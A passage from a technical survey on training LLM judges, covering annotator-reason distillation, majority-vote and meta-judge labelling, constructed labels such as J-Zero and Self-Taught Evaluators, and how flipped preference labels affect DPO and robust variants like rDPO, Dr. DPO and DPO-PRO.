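Here $T$ is the length of the judgment, $s_t$ is everything before position $t$, and $z$ is the annotator's reason. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Training changes only the judge that isn't given the reason, and the teacher's probabilities are a fixed target.

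Con-J's hints gave the model only the verdict, so it had to invent a rationale. Here a person supplies the reason, which can correct a judgment at the point where it goes wrong. The method doesn't need judgments that disagree, so it can also use items on which all the judgments agree.

Including the annotator's reason in the prompt has the most effect where the judge names its criteria. In an analysis of 102 judgments, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 17% of the tokens but 44% of the loss. In one judgment of a story, without the reason, the judge had an 83% probability of naming originality as a criterion. When the prompt included the annotator's reason, which stressed verifiable facts, the probability spread to alternatives such as correctness and fidelity.

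The reason can also have the opposite effect and concentrate the probability on a single word. Hong and colleagues suspected that this teaches the judge to memorise particular phrases, so they left out the 70% of positions in each judgment where the reason most reduced the teacher's uncertainty. The remaining positions include those where the reason spread the probability over more words.

They compared the method with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that rewards only the verdict, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters:

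| Test | Verdict reward only | Written reasons, all positions | Written reasons, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks' overall scores | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Written reasons helped most where the choice of criterion decides the verdict. In mathematics, where the criterion is obvious, rewarding right verdicts worked better. Without selecting positions, the gains and losses cancelled out. Leaving out 70% of positions at random gave an average of 79.6%, so the benefit depended on which positions remained. Leaving out 30% or 50% by the same ranking gave only 80.6% and 80.7%, respectively. These comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main result, so part of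 the 2.2-point lead over Dr. GRPO may come from picking the best setting.

Each judge also chose one of eight responses that another model had written to each creative-writing prompt, using a series of pairwise comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the chosen responses with reference answers. Responses picked by the judge trained on verdicts won 55.6% of the time, and those picked by the judge trained on written reasons at selected positions won 63.2%. The method depends on reasons that identify what decided the preference, and a generic comment such as "more helpful" would give the teacher little useful information.

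## Picking a judge's own judgments without known verdicts

Without a gold label, a developer can use a majority vote or a meta-judge. The developer can also produce two responses so that it is known in advance which should be better. All of these methods sometimes mark the wrong judgment as chosen, but they fail on different items.

### Majority vote

A majority vote takes any judgment with the most frequent score as the chosen one and any other judgment as the rejected one. It needs no second model or further calls. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to answers, preferring the answer that most samples reach. Voting on answers works best when they are short, since two essays rarely match word for word. Voting on judgments works for any kind of response because every judgment ends in a score or a verdict.

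How often a judge's majority vote is right depends on how its errors are spread over the items. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two responses about 70% of the time, and each judges every item nine times. The first judge is right 70% of the time on every item, and its majority vote is right on 90% of items. The second is right 95% of the time on seven items in ten and 10% of the time on the other three. Its majority vote is right on only 70% of items, no better than a single judgment.

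The gap is wider in the training data, because items with more disagreement yield more pairs. If the developer pairs every majority judgment with every minority one, the flip rate is 13% for the first judge and 45% for the second. A gold label would produce correct pairs from the items the second judge usually gets wrong, while the majority vote produces pairs that reinforce the judge's mistakes.

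Requiring stronger agreement helps the first judge much more than the second. If the developer keeps only items whose votes split eight to one, the first judge's flip rate falls from 13% to 0.3%, but the second judge's falls only from 45% to 36%. A threshold removes items on which a judge's votes are closely divided, and the second judge's votes are seldom closely divided when it is wrong.

When the judge gives scores on a scale, the vote can also be slightly wrong. Suppose ten judgments of response B in the ice example give one 2, two 3s, five 4s and two 5s. The next table counts the possible pairs when the two scores must differ by at least one or at least two points, in either direction.

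| Correct score according to | Chosen judgments | Pairs, margin of 1 or more | Pairs, margin of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: 4 | five | 25 | 5 |
| Gold label: 5 | two | 16 | 6 |
| Gold label: 3 | two | 16 | 4 |
| Gold label: 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

If the right score is 5, ten of the 25 pairs from the vote are backwards, because they prefer a 4 to a 5. The other fifteen prefer a 4 to a 3 or a 2, which still moves the judge toward the right score. If the two scores in a pair must differ by at least two points, only the five pairs that prefer a 4 to the 2 remain, and none is backwards.

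More generally, if the most frequent score is at most one point from the right one, a judgment at least two points from the most frequent score can't be closer to the right score than the chosen judgment is. The margin therefore protects against one-point errors in the vote, but not against errors of two points or more, and it discards most of the pairs.

### Meta-judges

A vote can't separate two judgments that give the same score, but a meta-judge also reads the rationales. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as policy, judge and meta-judge. The researchers made pairs of judgments as follows:

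1. For each prompt, they took the response whose scores had the highest variance. Among the four ice answers in the first example, B (3, 4, 4, 5) and D (2, 2, 1, 3) tie with a variance of 0.5, and a random draw would decide between them.
2. The meta-judge compared every two judgments of that response in both orders. Its prompt contained the question, the response, the two judgments and the judge's rubric, and it gave its reasoning before naming a winner.
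3. They added up each judgment's wins, with weights that offset the meta-judge's position bias.
4. They fitted an Elo rating to each judgment, as chess federations do for players.
5. The judgment with the highest rating became the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest rating the rejected one. The meta-judge tended to prefer long judgments, so the researchers dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded a length limit.

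The eleven judgments of a response make 55 pairs and 110 comparisons, or up to 550,000 comparisons in a round of 5,000 prompts.

The weights in the third step depend on $f$, the share of all wins that went to the judgment shown first. A win counts $1-f$ if the judgment was shown first and $f$ if it was shown second. If $f$ is 60%, a judgment that wins in both orders gets $0.4+0.6=1$. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first in both orders, the two tie at 0.4 each.

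The ratings $\varepsilon$ are the numbers that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n}B_{mn}\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n),$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of wins of judgment $m$ over judgment $n$. This is the Bradley-Terry assumption that also underlies DPO. The fit produces a ranking even when the comparisons contradict each other, for example when P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

### How the meta-judge failed

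The meta-judge developed strong biases after a single round of training:

| Share of comparisons won by | First round | After one round of training |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The judgment shown first, when scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| The judgment shown first, when scores differed | 41.1% | 56.2% |

The judge also changed. Its average score on a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds.

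These changes probably reinforced each other. In the first round, the meta-judge moderately preferred judgments with higher scores, so the chosen judgments gave higher scores on average than the rejected ones. DPO amplified that difference, and the model began to give higher scores. The same model then served as the meta-judge, where a model that scores higher will also rate high scores as more accurate. Picking the response with the most varied scores may have made this worse, since its judgments differ most clearly in the score.

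By the second round, the meta-judge's choices added almost no information beyond the scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 97.7% of the time. When the scores were equal, it usually chose the judgment shown first, and only 12% of wins went to the one shown second. A judgment that wins in both orders must win once from second place, so at most about a quarter of the equal-score pairs had the same winner in both orders. The weights prevent position bias from favouring either judgment, but they can't recover a preference when the meta-judge chose only by position.

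It is unclear whether the training improved the judge. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the first round, 57.7% after one round, 66.6% after two and 63.0% after four. The researchers made pairs of judgments only in the first two rounds, and they name position bias as an obstacle to further improvement. The test had only 190 prompts, so some of this variation is probably noise.

The policy improved, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.5% for the same loop without pairs of judgments. But the lead was only 0.6 points after three rounds, and most of it appeared in the fourth round, two rounds after the judge training had stopped. The two runs also used different settings of the length rule in the last round, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of training the judge.

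In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) found the same preference for high scores with a different design. Their meta-judge rated one judgment at a time from 1 to 5, so there were no positions or Elo ratings. They instructed it to focus on the quality of the reasoning and not to let a high or low score bias its rating. It still favoured judgments that gave higher scores, and the researchers concluded that their model wasn't capable of meta-judging.

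A developer can check for this bias before training by counting how often the chosen judgment gives the higher score. One remedy is to balance the data by keeping equal numbers of pairs where the chosen judgment gives the higher score and pairs where it gives the lower one. Among comparisons between judgments with different scores, balancing would have kept about three quarters in the first round of Meta-Rewarding and about 5% in the second. Correcting the bias before the first round therefore discards much less data than correcting it afterward.

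Other models can also serve as meta-judges. Silva and colleagues describe a system in which several models rate each judgment and only those rated above a threshold are kept. It raised precision on JudgeBench by more than 15% and did 8% better than a single meta-judge. The system filters judgments but doesn't train a judge on them. Still, using a separate meta-judge would at least prevent an overly generous judge from approving its own judgments.

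### Labels from how the responses were made

A developer who deliberately makes one of two responses worse knows which is better without asking a human or a model, and can check the judge's verdicts against that answer.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, started from 20,582 reasoning prompts that users had written to a chatbot. They had a model answer an altered version of each prompt and used that answer as the worse response to the original, a method EvalPlanner later adopted. For the ice question, the model might write a good explanation of why ice is slippery, which is a poor answer to why it floats.

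The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then compared the two responses up to 15 times. The researchers kept one judgment with the right verdict for each item, fine-tuned the original model on these judgments and repeated the process with the improved judge. They discarded judgments with the wrong verdict, so they trained with SFT rather than on preference pairs.

With constructed labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure reached 85.6% after one round with human labels from HelpSteer2, a data set of about 10,000 annotations, and levelled off at 87.0%.

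The type of flaw affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to write a bad answer, accuracy after one round was 80.7%, compared with 83.8% when they used answers to an altered prompt, probably because an openly bad answer is too easy to spot.

Most of the improvement came from hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, while the judge trained on human labels reached between 85% and 88%. Agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench barely rose, from 77.8% to 78.9%. The judge may have become particularly good at spotting responses that answer a slightly different question, which is only one way a response can be bad.

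*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for judges for images. The researchers had an 11-billion-parameter Llama model describe images and then insert errors, such as a wrong number or colour, into some of its descriptions. After four rounds of training on pairs of original and altered descriptions, along with other pairs, the judge's accuracy at detecting invented details had risen from 30% to 51%. Its accuracy on safety questions had hardly changed, at 32% and 33%. The researchers say the likely reason is that they had not created any unsafe responses.

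### J-Zero and the reliability of constructed labels

Constructed labels can also be wrong. The answer to the altered prompt may also suit the original, or the inserted error may replace an existing one. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such labels were right.

J-Zero trains three models together. A Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The Challenger earns a reward when the Solver scores badly, and the Solver earns a reward when it scores well. The judge is a reward model that returns only a number, so there are no rationales or verdicts to rank. It trains on pairs of responses, and the order within each pair comes from one of two rules:

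- The Solver's answer beats the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer.
- An answer that combines solutions to several subtasks beats the Solver's direct answer. The Challenger splits the task and combines the parts, and the Solver solves each part.

Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the two responses in both orders and left out ties. In the first round, Claude agreed that the Solver's answer was better in 87.9% of cases. This fell to about 66% over ten rounds, probably because the tasks became hard enough that both models answered badly. Under the subtask rule, agreement rose instead. Claude preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, because a Solver that can't yet handle the parts gains nothing from splitting a task. This rose to more than half from the fourth round and eventually to 70% to 80%.

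The judge's training data contained equal numbers of both kinds, so only about 55% of the labels in the first round agreed with Claude, barely better than chance. Agreement later rose to around 70%.

The researchers also ran the loop with a frozen judge and with each kind of pair alone. The Solver started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 44.9 on tasks with checkable answers and 9.6 on open-ended ones. Its best average scores after training were:

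| Pairs used to train the judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen judge) | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Solver over Challenger | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Combined answer over direct answer | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training the judge helped most on open-ended tasks. The run with the frozen judge kept up with the full method for the first three rounds, then levelled off. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the Solver becoming so good that the frozen judge could no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. The label checks suggest another possible reason. Most of the subtask labels were wrong during those same three rounds, so the trained judge may not have had much of an advantage yet. An easy test would be to leave out the subtask pairs until the fourth round.

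A judge trained on constructed labels could also learn to recognise how a response was made. An answer combined from several parts may be longer or better organised than a direct one, and the judge could learn to reward that appearance. On RM-Bench, however, training seems to have made the judge rely less on appearance. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the worse response looks more polished, and fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on pairs where the better response does.

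Chu and colleagues argue that training the judge on its own labels would reinforce its biases. The Meta-Rewarding results make that plausible, but the J-Zero experiment doesn't test it, because the only comparison is between training the judge on constructed labels and not training it at all. The "zero data" loop uses no outside data, but its judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters as Challenger and Solver, the whole method raised the average over both kinds of task only from 30.6 to 31.7.

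### Gold labels, votes and meta-judges on the same judge

Trivedi and colleagues compared these ways of picking judgments. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score responses from 1 to 5 and to compare two responses, using data that contained both scores and rationales. This SFT judge then wrote ten judgments for each of 5,000 items at temperature 1. For each rule, the researchers formed all the pairs it allowed and trained the judge on them with DPO. When they used gold labels, the chosen judgment had to match the score in the original data.

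The next table gives each judge's score on RewardBench and the correlation of its scores with human scores on BiGGen Bench, a test with separate criteria for each task. The margin is the difference between the two judgments' scores.

| Rule for picking pairs | RewardBench | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT judge) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Gold label, margin of 1 or more | 0.73 | 0.46 |
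| Gold label, margin of 2 or more | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Majority vote, margin of 2 or more | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Meta-judge, margin of 2 or more | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The paper calls the meta-judge row "rationale-judge", but its appendix uses the name "Self-Assessment" for the meta-judge's instructions. A separate row with that name has 0.68 and 0.49, the same as no training. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two rows, so the meta-judge helped either a little or not at all, depending on which row reports its results.

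Gold labels with the wider margin did best on both measures, but they beat the majority vote by only 0.03 and 0.01. For the correlation with humans, the margin mattered more than the source of the label. Gold labels with the narrow margin left the judge worse than before, at 0.46, and a majority vote with the wide margin did clearly better. A judgment that is one point off may be quite reasonable, and the gold score itself may be a point too high or too low, but DPO treats such a pair like any other.

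An SFT judge trained to give scores without rationales reached 0.72 on RewardBench without any DPO, so the majority vote's gains there only made up for what the judge had lost by learning to write rationales. The majority vote gave a better correlation with humans, though, at 0.51 compared with 0.47.

When the SFT judge took a majority vote over five samples at test time, it scored 0.68 and 0.50, almost the same as with one sample. Training on majority-vote pairs brought it to 0.72 and 0.51. Some of this benefit must have come from something other than learning to give in one sample the answer it would give most often in many. Perhaps the judge also learned to avoid judgments that were far off, whose scores are wrong under almost any labelling.

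Trivedi and colleagues report one run per selection rule. Their SFT judge scores 0.68 on RewardBench in one table and 0.69 in another, so a difference of 0.01 means little. The ranking of gold label, majority vote and meta-judge could well change in a second run.

They also don't report how many pairs each rule produced. In the example with ten judgments, at the same margin, a vote gives five pairs and a gold label gives six, four or none, depending on the right score. A vote produces pairs from every item with enough disagreement, while a gold label produces none from items on which no judgment is right. The vote may therefore have had more data but also more errors. An experiment with equal numbers of pairs would show how much harm the errors do, and one with all the available pairs would show which rule a developer should prefer. This experiment can't separate these two questions.

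### When a vote beats an answer key

Lin and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their work on images. For questions with short answers, their model answered each question 16 times. One version of the training data paired the most frequent answer with a randomly chosen different one, if at least five answers agreed. The other version used an answer key to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The judge then compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its judgments for SFT only if both matched the label.

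On reasoning questions, the judge trained with majority votes did 8.6% better on average than the one trained with the answer key. On questions about the content of images, it did 9.5% better.

Majority-vote labels did better partly because more judgments passed the filter, which left more data. When the researchers cut the majority-vote data to the size of the answer-key data, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear. They suggest that some correct verdicts rest on bad reasons, such as style, but that also applies to majority-vote labels.

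A more specific explanation is that the two rules keep different questions. With an answer key, a question can be labelled even if the model answered it correctly only once in 16 attempts. A judge built from the same model can rarely tell which answer is right on such a question, so many of the judgments that pass the filter will be lucky guesses, since a judge that guesses independently in each order is right in both a quarter of the time. Requiring five matching answers removes many of these questions and leaves those that the model can mostly handle, where a right verdict is more likely to rest on sound reasoning.

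The vote in this study was also on answers, while Trivedi and colleagues' judges voted on scores. Wrong answers to a question tend to differ from each other. If 40% of the answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong ones, the right answer usually wins even though most attempts are wrong. A judge's scoring errors, however, can concentrate on one score. If a response deserves a 3 and a lenient judge gives it that score 40% of the time, a 4 half the time and a 5 otherwise, the vote usually settles on 4. When only two verdicts are possible, all the errors fall on the same one.

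Another reason errors probably did less damage in the image study is that it used SFT, which imitates only the judgments that pass the filter, so a wrong label adds a bad example. In DPO, a wrong label also makes a correct judgment the rejected one, and training lowers its probability relative to the bad one.

The two results are therefore compatible. A vote can match or beat an answer key when right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do and the key is used only as a filter. A vote is a weaker substitute when the judge's errors all go in the same direction, as when a judge is too generous. This explanation remains a hypothesis because neither study tested the other's setting.

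An answer key can be used for more than filtering a model's answers. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had several models answer about 8,300 medical questions ten times each. Even the strongest model, with 7 billion parameters, got more than 500 of them wrong all ten times. Filtering drops these questions, and a vote among the model's answers can only label them wrongly.

Zhong and colleagues used the answer key to save some of the failed attempts. They searched each one for a step where the reasoning had already reached the right answer, cut everything after it and had the model answer from there. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy after one round of SFT to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% when the key only filtered complete solutions. The method could also help with judgments, since a judge sometimes identifies the decisive error in its rationale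 before reaching the wrong verdict, but Zhong and colleagues tested it only on answers.

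## What wrong labels do to training

Every way of picking pairs gets some of them backwards, because scores are noisy, top candidates tend to be overrated, and a majority vote can be wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often preference labels are wrong: 19% to 37% for people, 15% to about 41% for language models, and 21% to 37% for reward models. The 20% flip rate used as the example in most of what follows is therefore fairly optimistic.

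The effect on training depends on whether the errors are random or follow some feature of the responses, such as length.

### Random flips and the DPO gradient

Let $h$ be the policy's implicit reward for the truly better response minus its implicit reward for the worse one, and let $e$ be the flip rate. A correctly labelled pair pushes $h$ up with weight $\sigma(-h)$. A flipped pair pushes it down with weight $\sigma(h)$. Since $\sigma(h)+\sigma(-h)=1$, the average push is

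$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-h)-e\,\sigma(h)=\sigma(-h)-e.$$

With clean labels the push would be $\sigma(-h)$, which shrinks as $h$ grows but never reaches zero. With flips it reaches zero at

$$h=\ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Flip rate | Average push at the start ($h=0$) | Margin at which learning stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | never |
| 10% | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
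| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At $h=1.39$, each flipped pair pushes four times as hard as each correct one, but there are four times as many correct ones, so the two effects cancel. A margin of 1.39 is still a strong preference. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the better response over the worse one have grown by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. On average, then, random flips below 50% slow and limit learning but don't reverse it.

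*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives a more general form for pairs on which people disagree. If a label favours the first response with probability $q$, learning stops at $\ln(q/(1-q))$. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response and 20% of labels are then flipped. $q$ falls from 0.90 to $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, and the stopping point falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

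All of this assumes that the policy can't fit pairs individually, so correct pairs cancel the effect of flipped ones. But a large model can, and each pair usually appears in the data with only one label. Suppose a flipped pair prefers "ice floats because it is cold" to the right explanation. If no similar, correctly labelled pair counteracts it, the policy can keep lowering its loss by making the wrong answer more likely, and $h$ for that pair falls without limit. A policy that memorised every pair would rank 20% of them wrongly, by large margins, whereas the averaged policy ranks all of them correctly. More passes through the same data make memorising more likely.

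### How much noise training can survive

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how wrong labels affect training. They trained the 770-million-parameter T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as an assistant, using gold labels from a larger model and flipping up to 50% of them. When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The model trained with 45% of labels flipped still won more than half of its comparisons, but training with 50% flipped made the model slightly worse.

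Uniform label flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in each response's score all did about the same damage at the same flip rate. A larger $\beta$, which ties the policy more closely to the reference, didn't help in general, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the results clearly worse.

The steep decline near 50% has a statistical explanation. At the start of training, flips multiply the average push by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the flip rate, but they don't reduce the random scatter of individual pushes. With the same scatter, detecting an average push half as large takes four times as much data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of this for DPO and related losses. Where good and bad examples are hard to separate, the number of pairs needed grows at least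 in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

They tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. The behaviours were wanting to remove safety precautions and being willing to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that can't communicate. The distance between the model's average internal representations of positive and negative examples was 5.1 for removing safety precautions and 18.3 for acausal trades. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates for acausal trades, then fell roughly linearly towards 50%. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both. The theory applies to single-token responses and training that stops early, so it doesn't cover memorisation.

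At 50%, more data doesn't help at all. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found that small models labelling pairs for themselves are at that point. The next table gives the share of pairs on which a model agreed with the original label:

| Data set | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
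|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 63.4% | 71.2% |
| Nectar | 49.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% |

HH-RLHF consists of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and people agree with each other on only about 63% of it. No model, including the largest, did better than chance on this data set. Optimising the prompt automatically changed the smallest model's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on any data set. A developer who wants a small model to label its own data should therefore first measure its accuracy on that kind of data.

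### Losses that allow for flips

Several losses are designed to correct for flipped labels without identifying which pairs are wrong. Let $m$ be the policy's implicit reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and let $h$ be its implicit reward for the better response minus that for the worse one. Then $m=h$ for a correctly labelled pair and $m=-h$ for a flipped one. Let $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss.

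**Label smoothing.** Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. The loss treats every label as having a probability $e$ of being wrong:

$$(1-e)\,\ell(m)+e\,\ell(-m).$$

With label smoothing of $e$, the push on a single pair is $\sigma(-m)-e$, which reaches zero at $m=1.39$ when $e=0.2$. This limits memorising, because a flipped pair can push the margin no lower than $-1.39$. But smoothing doesn't cancel the flips. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the developer also smooths by 0.2, the average push is $\sigma(-h)-2e(1-e)$, or $\sigma(-h)-0.32$, and learning stops at a margin of 0.75 instead of 1.39.

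**The debiased loss.** *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m)-e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}.$$

For $e=0.2$, this is $1.33\,\ell(m)-0.33\,\ell(-m)$. Its average over correct and flipped labels is $\ell(h)$, the loss that clean labels would give, but its gradient has a higher variance. At the start of training, each pair's gradient is $1/(1-2e)$ times as large as in ordinary DPO, so the variance is 2.8 times as large at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as large at 40%. The subtraction also leaves the loss with no lower bound. As $m$ grows, the size of the gradient with respect to $m$ falls only to 0.33, so a flipped pair keeps moving the policy in the wrong direction even after the policy has begun to memorise it. In the paper's experiments, this loss (usually called rDPO) still did significantly better than DPO and cDPO, including with Llama-2-7B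 as the policy.

Distributionally robust losses are designed for a range of possible data distributions instead of a single flip rate. The best known is Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). In practice, it weights each pair in a batch in proportion to $\exp(-\ell(m)/\beta')$, where the developer chooses $\beta'$. With $\beta'=1$, the weight is $\sigma(m)$, so pairs that contradict the policy's current ranking count for less. The developer doesn't have to estimate the flip rate, but the weights help only if the policy ranks most pairs correctly.

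The next table compares the losses for a policy that has reached $h=1.39$, with 20% of labels flipped. A positive average moves the policy further towards the better response.

| Loss | Push up from a correct pair | Push down from a flipped pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, $e=0.2$ | 0 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Debiased, $e=0.2$ | 0.53 | 1.13 | +0.20 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.24 | 0.24 | +0.14 |

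Qu and colleagues compared these losses on Llama-2-7B, using HH-RLHF dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random, trained for one epoch, and had GPT-5.1 compare each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same data. A score of 0 means losing every comparison, 1 means parity with DPO, and 2 means winning every comparison. IPO is a variant of DPO that pulls each pair's margin towards a fixed value. The last row is PACMR-DPO, the researchers' own method.

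| Loss | Summaries: 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue: 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Debiased (rDPO) | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction in all six tests, as expected from the average push. Smoothing does address memorising, but one epoch leaves little time for that to happen. Dr. DPO beat the debiased loss at 20% and 30% label noise, perhaps because it avoids the very large pushes from flipped pairs. At 40%, where the policy's own ranking is less reliable, the advantage disappeared or reversed.

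### Estimating the noise

Label smoothing and the debiased loss both need a value for $e$. The direct way to get one is to relabel a random sample of pairs with gold labels. If 40 of 200 pairs turn out to be wrong, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the checker is also wrong at a known rate $g$, independently of the judge, and disagrees with the judge on a share $d$ of the pairs, then

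$$e=\frac{d-g}{1-2g}.$$

A checker with a 10% error rate that disagrees with 26% of the labels implies a flip rate of 20%.

Running the judge twice on the same pairs is cheaper but less informative. Two independent judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time disagree on 32% of pairs, so a developer could estimate the error rate from the rate of disagreement. But this misses any mistake the judge makes every time. CREAM, a method for self-rewarding loops, has the same limitation because it sets the amount of smoothing by how well two successive models agree.

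If a developer underestimates the flip rate, the debiased loss corrects only part of the problem. With a true flip rate of 20%, setting $e=0.1$ moves the stopping point from 1.39 to 1.95 instead of removing it. If the developer overestimates the rate, the loss overcorrects and rewards ever larger margins even on average.

A single rate also ignores the difference between close pairs and obvious ones. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use a separate probability $q$ for each pair. A developer can take it from the share of repeated verdicts, from the judge's token probabilities, or from the difference between two reward-model scores. Their method, DPO-PRO, then assumes that the true probability could be somewhat different and trains on the least favourable value:

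$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}.$$

The sign is the one that contradicts the policy's current ranking, the result stays between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ controls how cautious the method is. Suppose a judge prefers response A in eight of ten comparisons and the policy already prefers A. With $\rho=0.1$, the target probability falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and learning stops at a margin of 0.72 rather than 1.39. With the same $\rho$, a pair with $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65 teaches the policy no preference. If every judgment agrees, $q$ is 1 and the method is identical to DPO, so a mistake the judge makes every time still gets full weight.

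Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the source of the true preferences. The next table gives the share of answers that the reward model scored above the chosen response in the data:

| Loss | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
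| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

At 30% noise, DPO-PRO did worse than both other losses on this kind of measure, although the researchers write that it did better at every noise level. Its clearest gain is at 60%, where most labels are wrong and training pushes the model, on average, towards the worse response. A loss that makes the model learn less from those labels therefore does less harm. A developer with labels that bad would do better to stop training or reverse the labels.

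### Dropping, reweighting and correcting pairs

The other approach is to look for the wrong pairs. The simplest version drops doubtful ones, as a minimum score margin does. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the gold reward model was at least 80% confident, which removed more than half of the data. Filtering consistently improved the results when the errors were concentrated on close pairs, but it didn't help with uniform flips, because an obvious pair was then as likely to be wrong as a close one. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made every result worse. The experiment somewhat overstates the benefit of filtering, since a developer with access to the gold reward model would use its labels instead.

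PACMR-DPO keeps every pair but learns how much weight each should have. In theory, the weights should undo the effect of the flips. In the example where 90% of people prefer one response and 20% of labels flip, a label for that response would need 3.2 times the weight of a label against it. Calculating that ratio requires already knowing what people prefer, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights from the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. To train the network without clean labels, they translate the prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the policy prefers the same response for both versions.

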